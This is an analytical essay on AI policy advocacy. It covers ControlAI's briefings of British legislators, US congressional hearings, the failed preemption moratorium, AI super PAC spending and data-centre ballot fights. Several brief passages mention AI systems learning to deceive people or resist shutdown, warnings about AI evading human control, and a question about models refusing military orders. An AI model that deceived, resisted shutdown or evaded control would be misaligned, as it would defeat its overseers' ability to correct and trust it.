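ControlAI is a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people. It set out to approach politicians with no known position and ask them to take one, which Hall and Deardorff say lobbyists seldom do. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes the first several months. A little over a third of the politicians García Martínez met were MPs, about as many were members of the Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

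At first she looked for politicians with an interest in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to others as well. More of them agreed to meet than she expected. She kept writing to those who hadn't replied, and ended each meeting by asking who else might be interested. Most briefings involved two ControlAI staff and lasted about 45 minutes.

She estimates that 80% to 85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and that most of these had used it for little more than simple tasks such as help with a speech. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones. One politician was confident that a company's board would stop a system that was too dangerous. Many were surprised to learn that training can lead an AI system to deceive people or resist being shut down, even though engineers don't program it to.

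These are one campaigner's impressions, and she had no test to check them against, but an American advocate who writes as Mass_Driver tells similar stories. García Martínez quotes Mass_Driver, who visited at least five congressional offices in December 2024 where people were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Some of these offices belonged to members of a judiciary committee.

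ControlAI asked each politician to support a four-sentence statement. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called for action on the risk of extinction from AI. It also says that specialised AI is beneficial, that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that the government should keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. Staff and MPs who saw a draft warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three of the politicians who had met García Martínez had signed.

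Some politicians suspected that chief executives were exaggerating AI's dangers to attract investors. She responded by pointing to people with less to gain, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and employees who had been willing to give up valuable shares. ControlAI is a biased adviser too. Several MPs told her that they often heard from technology firms and were glad to hear another view, and listening to both sides is a sensible way to deal with their biases.

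García Martínez's later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, 126 with politicians and 14 with staff alone. By then, more than 100 politicians had backed the statement. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. Once there were 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and MPs were more willing to sign when people they trusted already had.

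### How impressive is the campaign?

Almost all of these figures come from ControlAI. The closest to an outside assessment is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They disclose this, and say that ControlAI commented on a draft. They count 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three staff worked on recruiting them.

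A comparison of ControlAI with eight other British campaigns placed it at or near the top for speed. Its ranking depends on who is counted. About half of the 93 people counted were MPs, or roughly 35 MPs a year.

| Campaign | Aim | MPs recruited | MPs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | about 46 in 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 in about 5½ years | about 35 |
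| People's Pledge | A referendum on leaving the EU | 87 in about a year | 87 |

ControlAI leads the People's Pledge and the climate campaign only if the count includes members of the Lords and the devolved legislatures. But matching an established climate campaign is a considerable achievement for three people who began with no contacts in Parliament and a subject that few members had considered. The People's Pledge had an easier start, since 61% of the public already wanted a referendum before it launched, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days.

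They estimate a success rate of about 48.5% among politicians who weren't already supporters when the meeting began. Briefings might persuade a smaller share of Parliament as a whole, because the members who accepted ControlAI's invitation were presumably more curious or more worried than those who didn't. Nobody has published how many members ControlAI invited. Some who signed might have done so without a briefing if they had been sent a one-page letter.

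The figures also suggest that many supporters signed without a briefing. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings. If each was with one politician who hadn't yet signed, about 80 signed afterwards, and the other 45 or so of the 125 supporters signed by email or before their meeting started. More would have signed without a briefing if some meetings were follow-ups, and fewer if several politicians attended the same meeting.

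### Signing and understanding

ControlAI treats a signature as a sign that a politician understands the issue. It is better evidence that she is willing to be publicly associated with it, which takes some courage but not much knowledge. The statement's opening sentence accurately reports what those scientists and executives said. Its last sentence asks the government to keep a promise from Labour's 2024 manifesto, which a loyal Labour MP could support without a view on extinction. A member can also sign because a trusted colleague has, without understanding the issue herself.

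Signing the statement also doesn't imply support for ControlAI's main goal. The statement asks for binding regulation, while ControlAI wants a ban on developing superintelligence. The Lords Library's guide says ControlAI has the support of over 100 parliamentarians and then explains that it advocates a ban, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that all of them want one. Some signatories have said in Parliament that they do.

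ControlAI could find out what its briefings teach by briefing a randomly chosen half of the members who have agreed to a meeting, then asking all of them the same few factual questions before briefing the rest. The questions might include whether Britain has a law requiring developers to test their models, or whether engineers can read a model's reasons from its code. The difference between the two halves' answers would measure learning, and the difference in the share who had signed would show how many signatures the briefings caused.

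### What followed in Parliament

Politicians have talked more about superintelligence since the briefings began. MPs discussed AI safety in a debate in December 2025, and some called for a ban. The Lords held two debates in January 2026, one of them on an international moratorium. On 18 March, a cross-party group led by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped to draft it, which is consistent with Hall and Deardorff's view that lobbyists help legislators who are already their allies.

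Politicians also had other reasons to pay attention to AI. In his question for one of the January debates, Lord Fairfax cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about AI systems that might evade human control. García Martínez herself says the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI progress have made politicians more attentive. ControlAI's work may explain why the speakers talked about superintelligence in particular, but MI5's warning would probably have got their attention anyway.

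Ministers, who decide what the government does, are the hardest people to reach. British ministers publish lists of whom they meet. For the five quarters to the end of 2025, lgonza's assessment counts at least 530 meetings about AI with companies or others in favour of AI, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry representatives outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and campaigners choose to focus on backbenchers. But backbenchers can't introduce government bills, and as of January 2026 the government still hadn't introduced the bill Labour had promised.

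On 30 July 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the campaign had "more than 125" supporters, almost the same number as in May. Growth may have slowed, or the campaign may not have updated its figure. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed she was amazed how far she had to scroll through the news to find OpenAI's part in the attack on Hugging Face. Politicians who get their news the same way as the public can miss even a major warning sign.

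ControlAI has begun using its approach abroad. Andrea (2026), who testified for it in Canada, reports that by March it had briefed a total of 279 lawmakers, as well as more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. In Washington it mostly meets staff. In about nine months it briefed only 18 members of Congress in person, according to lgonza's assessment.

### Experiments on legislators

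*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on how information affects legislators. Working with a think tank on AI, the researchers randomly assigned more than 7,300 American state legislative offices to receive one of three kinds of message. Some offices received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a mistaken facial recognition match. Others received factual information with a fact sheet, and a comparison group received only a description of the think tank. Each message also invited the legislator to a webinar.

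Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it, so engagement doesn't necessarily mean that anyone learned anything. Compared with the description alone, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. These relative increases may be small in absolute terms. If 5% of the comparison group had engaged, for example, a 34% increase would bring the figure to 6.7%.

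*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) found that well-staffed legislatures engaged much more with the messages they were sent than legislatures that meet for only a few weeks a year. Sending out more information could therefore widen the gap between them. But legislators in states that hadn't yet passed any AI laws were also more likely to engage, so inexperience doesn't imply a lack of interest. Messages about ethics drew as much engagement as messages about economic competition, regardless of the legislator's party.

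*How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort and three colleagues, also measured what governments did, in an experiment with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one part, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy studies, valued studies with larger samples more, and changed their beliefs when they saw the results. In another part, telling mayors about evidence that sending taxpayers reminder letters increases tax payments made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

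Research usually has a harder route into policy than it did with tax reminder letters. The letters are cheap and bring in money, hardly anyone lobbies against them, and a mayor can order them without a vote. A state senator who learns something about frontier AI has to persuade colleagues to pass a bill, while companies and campaigners try to sway their votes. Evidence on AI risk is also much less settled than evidence on tax letters.

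Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, about an experiment he ran while working for a caucus in a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills, met with about 75 legislators, and used random assignment to see how information about a bill changed their positions. The Niskanen Center adds that lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues and follow when those colleagues change their minds. If this holds for AI, a campaign could improve many votes by teaching a few respected members thoroughly, but any mistake it taught them could spread the same way.

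### Congress in 2026

AI companies did much of the teaching about AI in Washington in 2026. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Anthropic had just withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws, and OpenAI was releasing a similar model in stages. OpenAI said it had briefed several other committees and the White House that week. Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff.

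At around the same time, presenters showed the committee's members how AI models with their safeguards disabled could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" and said that AI needed guardrails. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said Congress was "light years behind". The demonstration showed only what the models would output, and members would need other evidence to judge how much that helps an attacker who can also use a search engine.

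Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and companies that use the technology. SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI* describes members raising largely different concerns. One asked about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about fake pornography, and a third about models that might refuse military orders on moral grounds. Republican Eli Crane of Arizona asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", while Republican Eric Burlison of Missouri asked how districts could attract AI companies.

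Robert Atkinson, the founder of ITIF, told members of Congress that he didn't think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its lead if Congress ignored the security problems. Members couldn't settle this disagreement in an afternoon, but they heard several views at once, which they couldn't do in a private meeting with a single company.

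By September, the attack on Hugging Face had given senators a specific incident to ask about. Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and planned a subcommittee investigation. Bernie Sanders planned a closed briefing with Hinton, Ajeya Cotra and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, all of whom worry about losing control of AI. Sanders was also planning a bill to ban superintelligence, so he had chosen speakers who were likely to support his case. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill. LaCasse reports that, according to Semafor's sources, their main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned of human extinction.

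### What lobbying records leave out

Companies that lobby the US government have to report their lobbying spending every quarter. For 2024, Meta reported about $24 million, OpenAI about $1.8 million and Anthropic about $700,000. Mass_Driver counted 299 federal lobbyists for Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and OpenAI that year, or more than one for every two members of Congress. Only 18 of them worked for OpenAI. The other companies also lobby about taxes, competition law and much else, and the filings don't break down spending by subject.

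US lobbying filings list the bills a company lobbied on and whether it contacted the House, the Senate or an agency, but not which members it met or what it told them. They therefore can't show whether developers mainly lobby their allies, as Hall and Deardorff predict. In Britain, ministers disclose their meetings with companies but MPs don't. A useful record would include the legislator, the lobbyist and the subject of each meeting. The European Parliament comes close, because since 2023 all its members have had to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists.

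### Events or advocates?

The table lists what came shortly before some of these occasions, and who supplied the information.

| Occasion | What came before it | Who informed the legislators |
|---|---|---|
| Lords debate, January 2026 | MI5's warning; a year of ControlAI briefings | Lords Library, ControlAI |
| House Homeland Security staff briefings, April | Anthropic and OpenAI restricting access to new models | Anthropic and OpenAI |
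| House Oversight roundtable | The announcement of Mythos | Executives, academics, think tanks |
| Hawley's inquiry, September | The attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI, if it answered |
| Sanders's briefing, September | The attack on Hugging Face; Coxon's resignation | Hinton, Tegmark, Cotra |
| Senate talks on a safety bill, September | Coxon's resignation | Not reported |

An event preceded each of them. That fits the fire-alarm theory, although the people who raised the alarm were often not the victims. Anthropic drew attention to Mythos by announcing it, and Coxon drew attention to the race between AI companies by resigning. The events affected when legislators paid attention, and companies and advocates provided most of what they then heard. Sanders could assemble his speakers quickly because campaigners had spent years preparing the case, and Cotra had evidence to present because OpenAI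 had let her investigate.

The table probably exaggerates the importance of events. Journalists report a briefing when it relates to something in the news, so routine meetings between a lobbyist and a friendly office seldom appear. ControlAI held most of its meetings in Britain in months when no AI incident dominated the headlines. Even if legislators had been hearing about AI all along, an event would seem to have prompted whatever they did next.

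Some House Democrats want to depend less on both. In September, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu were pressing for a select committee on AI, with the power to demand documents and testimony, if their party won the House in November. Members of the committees that already deal with AI might object to losing some of their jurisdiction. The new committee could check on developers routinely instead of waiting for someone to report a problem, asking them every few months what had gone wrong in their tests. It would need staff who knew which logs to request, and most of the people best qualified for those jobs work for the developers.

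## Did informed minorities get their way on AI in 2025 and 2026?

The models of attention predict that a small group that follows an issue closely will beat a larger one that doesn't, unless another small group wants the opposite or most voters start to care. Americans fought over several AI questions between May 2025 and the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and those fights allow a rough test. The test requires knowing why each winner won, because a group can win for reasons unrelated to what it knew.

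### How the moratorium failed

On 11 May 2025, Republicans on a House committee published a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. It took up about two pages of a budget bill more than a thousand pages long. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill. On 3 June she wrote that she hadn't known the clause was there and would have voted no if she had. Her vote alone could have defeated the bill, although party leaders would presumably have dropped the clause first. So the clause got through the House partly because a legislator hadn't read it, which is how narrow interests win in the models, but other people had read it.

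| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | 40 state attorneys general from both parties | Wrote to Congress opposing the clause |
| 19 May | More than 100 organisations, led by Demand Progress | Sent a joint letter against it |
| 3 June | 260 state legislators, from all 50 states | Wrote to Congress opposing it |
| 5 June | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Argued against it in the *New York Times* |
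| 27 June | 17 Republican governors | Asked Senate and House leaders to remove it |
| 29–30 June | Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee | Agreed to a five-year version, then withdrew her support |
| 1 July | The Senate | Struck it out by 99 votes to 1 |

State officials are the kind of group Olson thought would organise easily. There are only about fifty state attorneys general, each employs lawyers who can read a federal bill, and the clause would have blocked laws they enforce. They objected within five days, when few voters could have heard of it.

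The Senate version gave states a second reason to object. Budget bills may contain only provisions about spending and revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to a federal broadband programme. States that regulated AI heavily would lose access to $500 million in new money. Democrats said the wording would also let the Commerce Department take back some of the $42.45 billion already in the programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). Supporters of the clause disputed this, but governors whose states had unfinished rural networks had reason to worry.

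Opposition to the clause was less complete than the final vote suggests. Cruz voted to strike it, evidently because it was going to fail anyway, but two days earlier he had still been negotiating to save it. Republicans held 53 Senate seats and the vice president could break a tie, so with Democrats united against the clause, four Republican dissenters were enough to defeat it. A group that wanted to stop the moratorium therefore had to persuade only a few senators rather than the general public.

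The models describe the House stage well. The Senate stage looks more like a contest between well-informed blocs, in which state officials, child-safety campaigners and musicians' representatives outweighed the companies that wanted the clause. The industry was also divided, as Amodei's article showed. Senators may also have been responding to the public, since polls that described the moratorium in plain words found majorities against it. Because the winning groups and the majority of the public wanted the same thing, it's impossible to tell from the vote which of them the senators were listening to.

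### Preemption after the moratorium

Supporters of preemption tried several other routes over the next 17 months.

| When | Route | What became of it by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | The annual defence bill | House Republican leaders gave up on 2 December 2025 |
| December 2025 | An executive order | The Justice Department set up a task force; other parts moved slowly |
| March 2026 | A package of children's online safety bills | Congress had passed no preemption |
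| June–July 2026 | The Obernolte–Trahan draft, then the FRONTIER Act | Trahan was rewriting it |
| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement | The agency had asked for comments; critics said it lacked the power |

Republican governors and legislators helped block both the moratorium and the defence-bill attempt. After President Trump signed the executive order, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida argued that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Only Congress can override state laws directly, so the order instead told officials to sue states and withhold some federal funds. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department still hadn't finished the list of state laws it was meant to produce within 90 days.

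In the next attempt, House Republican leaders hoped to add preemption to children's safety bills that Democrats might support, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*, which relays a *Washington Post* newsletter.

The exemptions are the best evidence for the models. The deal that Blackburn briefly accepted would have spared state laws on children's safety and on the use of musicians' voices and likenesses. Under the December order, any federal law should leave alone state rules on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and governments' own use of AI, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026). The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also protect state laws on children and government purchasing, but it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and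 incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. Parents, musicians and residents near data centres have organised groups looking out for them, and negotiators repeatedly exempted what those groups cared about but still proposed to block the state rules that concern frontier developers most directly.

A more innocent explanation is that a catastrophe caused by a frontier model wouldn't stop at a state border, so it makes sense for Congress to deal with that risk and leave children's safety to the states. Even Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who opposes broad preemption, wants a similar division, according to Keith.

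Opponents also won larger concessions each time they blocked preemption. The moratorium had included no federal duties for developers, and Adam Thierer, who studies technology policy at the R Street Institute, told Roll Call that the main objection to it was that "you can't preempt something with nothing". The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, but it would also have required large developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

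Trahan's outline of 19 November went further by letting stricter state laws stand. She published it 16 days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and that change of control is enough to explain why she no longer had to give her Republican co-author what he wanted. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. She will still need some Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats, and President Trump can veto whatever passes.

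These hurdles favour whoever is content with the current law. They helped opponents of preemption in 2025 and 2026, and they will help developers if the new Congress tries to pass strict safety rules. Some of the apparent power of informed minorities comes from how easy it is to block legislation in Washington.

Opponents of state regulation did better in Colorado. The state had passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it and the legislature had already postponed it once.

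### Super PAC money

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and a nonprofit, began in August 2025 to elect members of Congress who want a single national AI policy with light regulation. Its biggest donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that showed in 2024 that an industry could use money to punish its critics. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, gets much of its money from Anthropic.

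| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Reported receipts | $125 million in 2025 | $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| On Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million in support |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The spending and results come from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First's total is the group's own figure. The group's receipts come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which reviewed Federal Election Commission (FEC) records.

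*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that Leading the Future's $125 million was the network's own total, and that its main committee's FEC filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. The rest may have gone to other parts of the network, or the total may include money that donors had only promised. Outsiders can't fully check the total because the nonprofit's donors can stay secret.

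Leading the Future's success rate is less impressive than it looks because the group backed many candidates in safe seats. In Senate primaries in Louisiana and Oklahoma, for example, it supported front-runners whom the president had already endorsed, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 97% chance of winning without its help and the other eight each had a 30% chance. About 41 would then be expected to win even if the group changed no results, which is how many won. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report summarized in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

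Both networks spent mostly on primaries, where fewer people vote and many voters don't know the candidates. They spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general elections, according to an analysis of FEC records by The Intercept, relayed by HR NEWS. That made sense if they wanted influence over future legislators, since the winner of a safe seat's primary is nearly certain to enter Congress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee in North Carolina, which may have mattered in her narrow Democratic primary win.

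Candidates don't always support the policies their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among the candidates it helped most, called for federal guardrails. Meanwhile, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's support.

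The voting models do not include money, but their prediction about evenly matched blocs may apply here because the two networks had similar budgets. Both budgets were small compared with the $166 million that Fairshake spent or the more than $445 million that Musk spent.

### What the Bores primary can show

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act. In 2025 he entered a crowded Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan, and in November Leading the Future chose him as its first target. According to *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), he wasn't close to being the front-runner, and the attack boosted his campaign by letting him tell voters that the AI industry feared him.

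Leading the Future (2025) announced its first advertisements in the race on 10 December, saying that it supported candidates who would advance a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework" for AI. The advertisements that drew the most attention, however, attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a software company whose customers include the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its work for the agency. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir.

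The choice of subject suggests that the group didn't expect Manhattan Democrats to turn against Bores for regulating AI. It also made the advertisements a poor cue, because a voter who saw one would learn that Bores had a connection with immigration enforcement, but not that its funders objected to the RAISE Act. The advertisements carried the name of Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm.

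Few Americans would have recognised either name. In an April 2026 Politico poll, 9% said they had heard of Leading the Future, according to secondhand accounts. (The British company that ran the poll has the same name as the rival network, Public First.) If people falsely claimed to know the group as often as registered voters claimed to know Moros, a fictional company, the true share was about 7%. A larger share of voters in Bores's district had probably heard of it, because he talked about it constantly.

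Bores lost in June, even though AI money favored him, with $15 million spent on his side and $8 million against him. The election was also not a referendum on AI safety among the district's Democrats, given what the advertisements discussed and how many other candidates ran.

An underdog's loss is weak evidence that attacks on him worked. If Bores had a 20% chance of winning against ineffective attacks and a 5% chance against effective ones, he would lose 80% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should raise her estimate that the attacks were effective from 50% to only about 54%.

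Leading the Future may have cared more about what other legislators learned from the race. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI regulation. Its success would be hard to measure, because nobody can easily count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce. But Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act a month after the group announced its campaign against the Act's sponsor, and members of Congress kept introducing AI bills.

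The campaign also hurt the group's fundraising. OpenAI employees objected so strongly after the primary that Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give again.

### Data centres

Opponents of data centres had much more success at the ballot box. In November 2026, voters considered 41 local measures to restrict data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, and sided with the industry only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Other counts differ slightly. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, count 44 wins in 47 contests for More Perfect Union, an advocacy group that opposes the industry, and report that 77% of the 265,967 votes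 cast favoured restrictions.

This success isn't representative of local opinion. A measure usually reaches the ballot because local opponents have organised, so towns that welcome a data centre are unlikely to hold a vote. But national surveys also find widespread opposition. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that in an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres in their own communities, as did 52% of Republicans.

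Olson's theory suggests that the companies would win these fights, because a developer may have billions of dollars at stake in one site, while a neighbour might lose a few thousand. The companies also know about a project first and often negotiate in private. The result seems to have changed because residents found out about the projects. They could see the site, hear the machinery and compare electricity bills. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reports that more than 500 local jurisdictions had adopted moratoriums or bans before the election.

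Residents must have taken an interest for reasons other than the chance of casting the deciding vote, such as worry about their homes, conversations with neighbours, or the hope of influencing a council member in person. More Perfect Union's figures imply an average of about 5,700 votes per measure. If the side that was behind had a one in ten chance of winning, Ord's formula gives each voter at least a 1 in 28,500 chance of deciding the result. With $10,000 at stake and the same improvement in judgement as Denise's, ten hours of reading would be worth at least 7 cents. That is about 2,000 times its value in a presidential election, but still far below the $200 cost.

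Nobody seems to have tested how much they learned. The August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15%, distrust of AI or its industry in 13% and higher utility costs in 10%. One respondent said that local water and electricity prices had "more than doubled" since a data centre arrived. That may be true, but the survey didn't check, and bills can rise for several reasons. Even the researchers' article describes an "outright ban on data center construction in Ohio", but the bans Truthout describes were in 11 municipalities.

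Attention follows visible stakes, as the models predict. But the majority agreed with the activists, so this wasn't a victory for a minority. Organised residents got the question onto the ballot, and large majorities then decided it. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an exit poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

Politicians noticed the opposition to data centres. Governor Greg Abbott, who had called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025, announced in 2026 that the state would stop issuing data-centre permits, though the advocacy group Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised a moratorium. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat the Republican senator Jon Husted after running advertisements that called him "the face of data centers". An internal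 Republican committee memo called the issue "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

Data centres may not have decided these elections, since Trump's approval rating stood at 38% in early exit polls and Democrats were winning in states and districts of all kinds. More Perfect Union counts at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had called for a federal moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. It doesn't say how many such candidates lost, so we can't tell from this figure whether the position helped. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after adjustment for party and ideology. This suggests that the issue may have won Democrats some votes, but people who already intended to vote Democratic may have adopted the position after hearing it from their candidate.

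A better test would compare Democrats who campaigned on data centres with Democrats who didn't, in places that voted similarly in 2024. If the first group gained two or three points more than the second, the issue could have decided a few close races but not caused a national landslide.

### Was AI a voting issue?

Concern about AI was broad well before the campaign. In August 2025, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 71% of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten wanted the government to keep AI under human control showed similar unease. But people can worry about AI and still vote based on other issues, such as petrol prices, so salience needs a separate measure.

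| Survey in 2026 | What it asked | Result for AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punchbowl News, April | Senior congressional staff: the three issues that would matter most to voters | 6% (AI or data centres) | Inflation, 93% |
| Pew Research Center, before the election | Registered voters: issues "very important" to their vote | 44%, 11th of 16 | The economy, 84% |
| AP Voter Poll, election | Voters: "crucial" factors | About 25% | Government corruption, more than 50% |
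| NBC exit poll, election | Voters: "crucial" or "major" factors | 56% (AI and data centres) | Cost of living, about 90% in the AP's figures |

The first row, from Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), shows staff's expectations about voters, not voters' own views. Those expectations may help explain how legislators behaved in the spring, because an aide who believed that voters wouldn't be thinking about AI had little reason to worry about their reaction when a lobbyist called about preemption.

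Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) gives the clearest ranking. In it, 44% of voters called AI "very important", with 54% of those supporting Democratic candidates and 34% of those supporting Republicans saying so. Voters could give that answer for any number of the 16 issues listed, and the results add up to an average of about eight issues per voter, so AI did slightly worse than a typical issue on the list.

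The exit poll makes AI look more important, partly because its question was easier to agree with. Its 56% includes the 33% of respondents who chose "major" as well as the 23% who chose "crucial". The question also combined AI with data centres, so a voter who cared only about her electricity bill would count.

The election-day reports shouldn't count as separate confirmations either. The five national television news networks and the Associated Press all used the same voter survey in 2025, according to SSRS (2025), the polling firm that runs it. The 2026 results are so alike that they probably shared a survey again. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but this finding may well come from the same answers as NBC's.

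In all of the surveys, other subjects mattered more than AI. About nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, according to *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt*, an AP article published by Boston 25 News (2026). Voters who had to choose the most important issue put the economy first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026). Nobody asked voters the same question about AI before and after the summer's incidents, so how much its importance grew is unknown.

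Politicians' behaviour suggests that ignoring data centres, at least, had become politically risky. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, while 8% liked such leaders. Truthdig's *AI’s No-Good, Very Bad Election* cites a Semafor count of more than 130 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Few candidates had advertised on the subject a year earlier.

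Frontier AI safety is much less visible than a building site, and none of these surveys measured separately whether voters cared about it. When Congress returns to the FRONTIER Act in January, it will have to decide who judges whether a state's law is "more protective" than the federal one. That decision could determine whether SB 53 and the RAISE Act survive. Few voters are likely to hear about the clause, but developers' lobbyists and the state attorneys general will probably follow changes to it closely.
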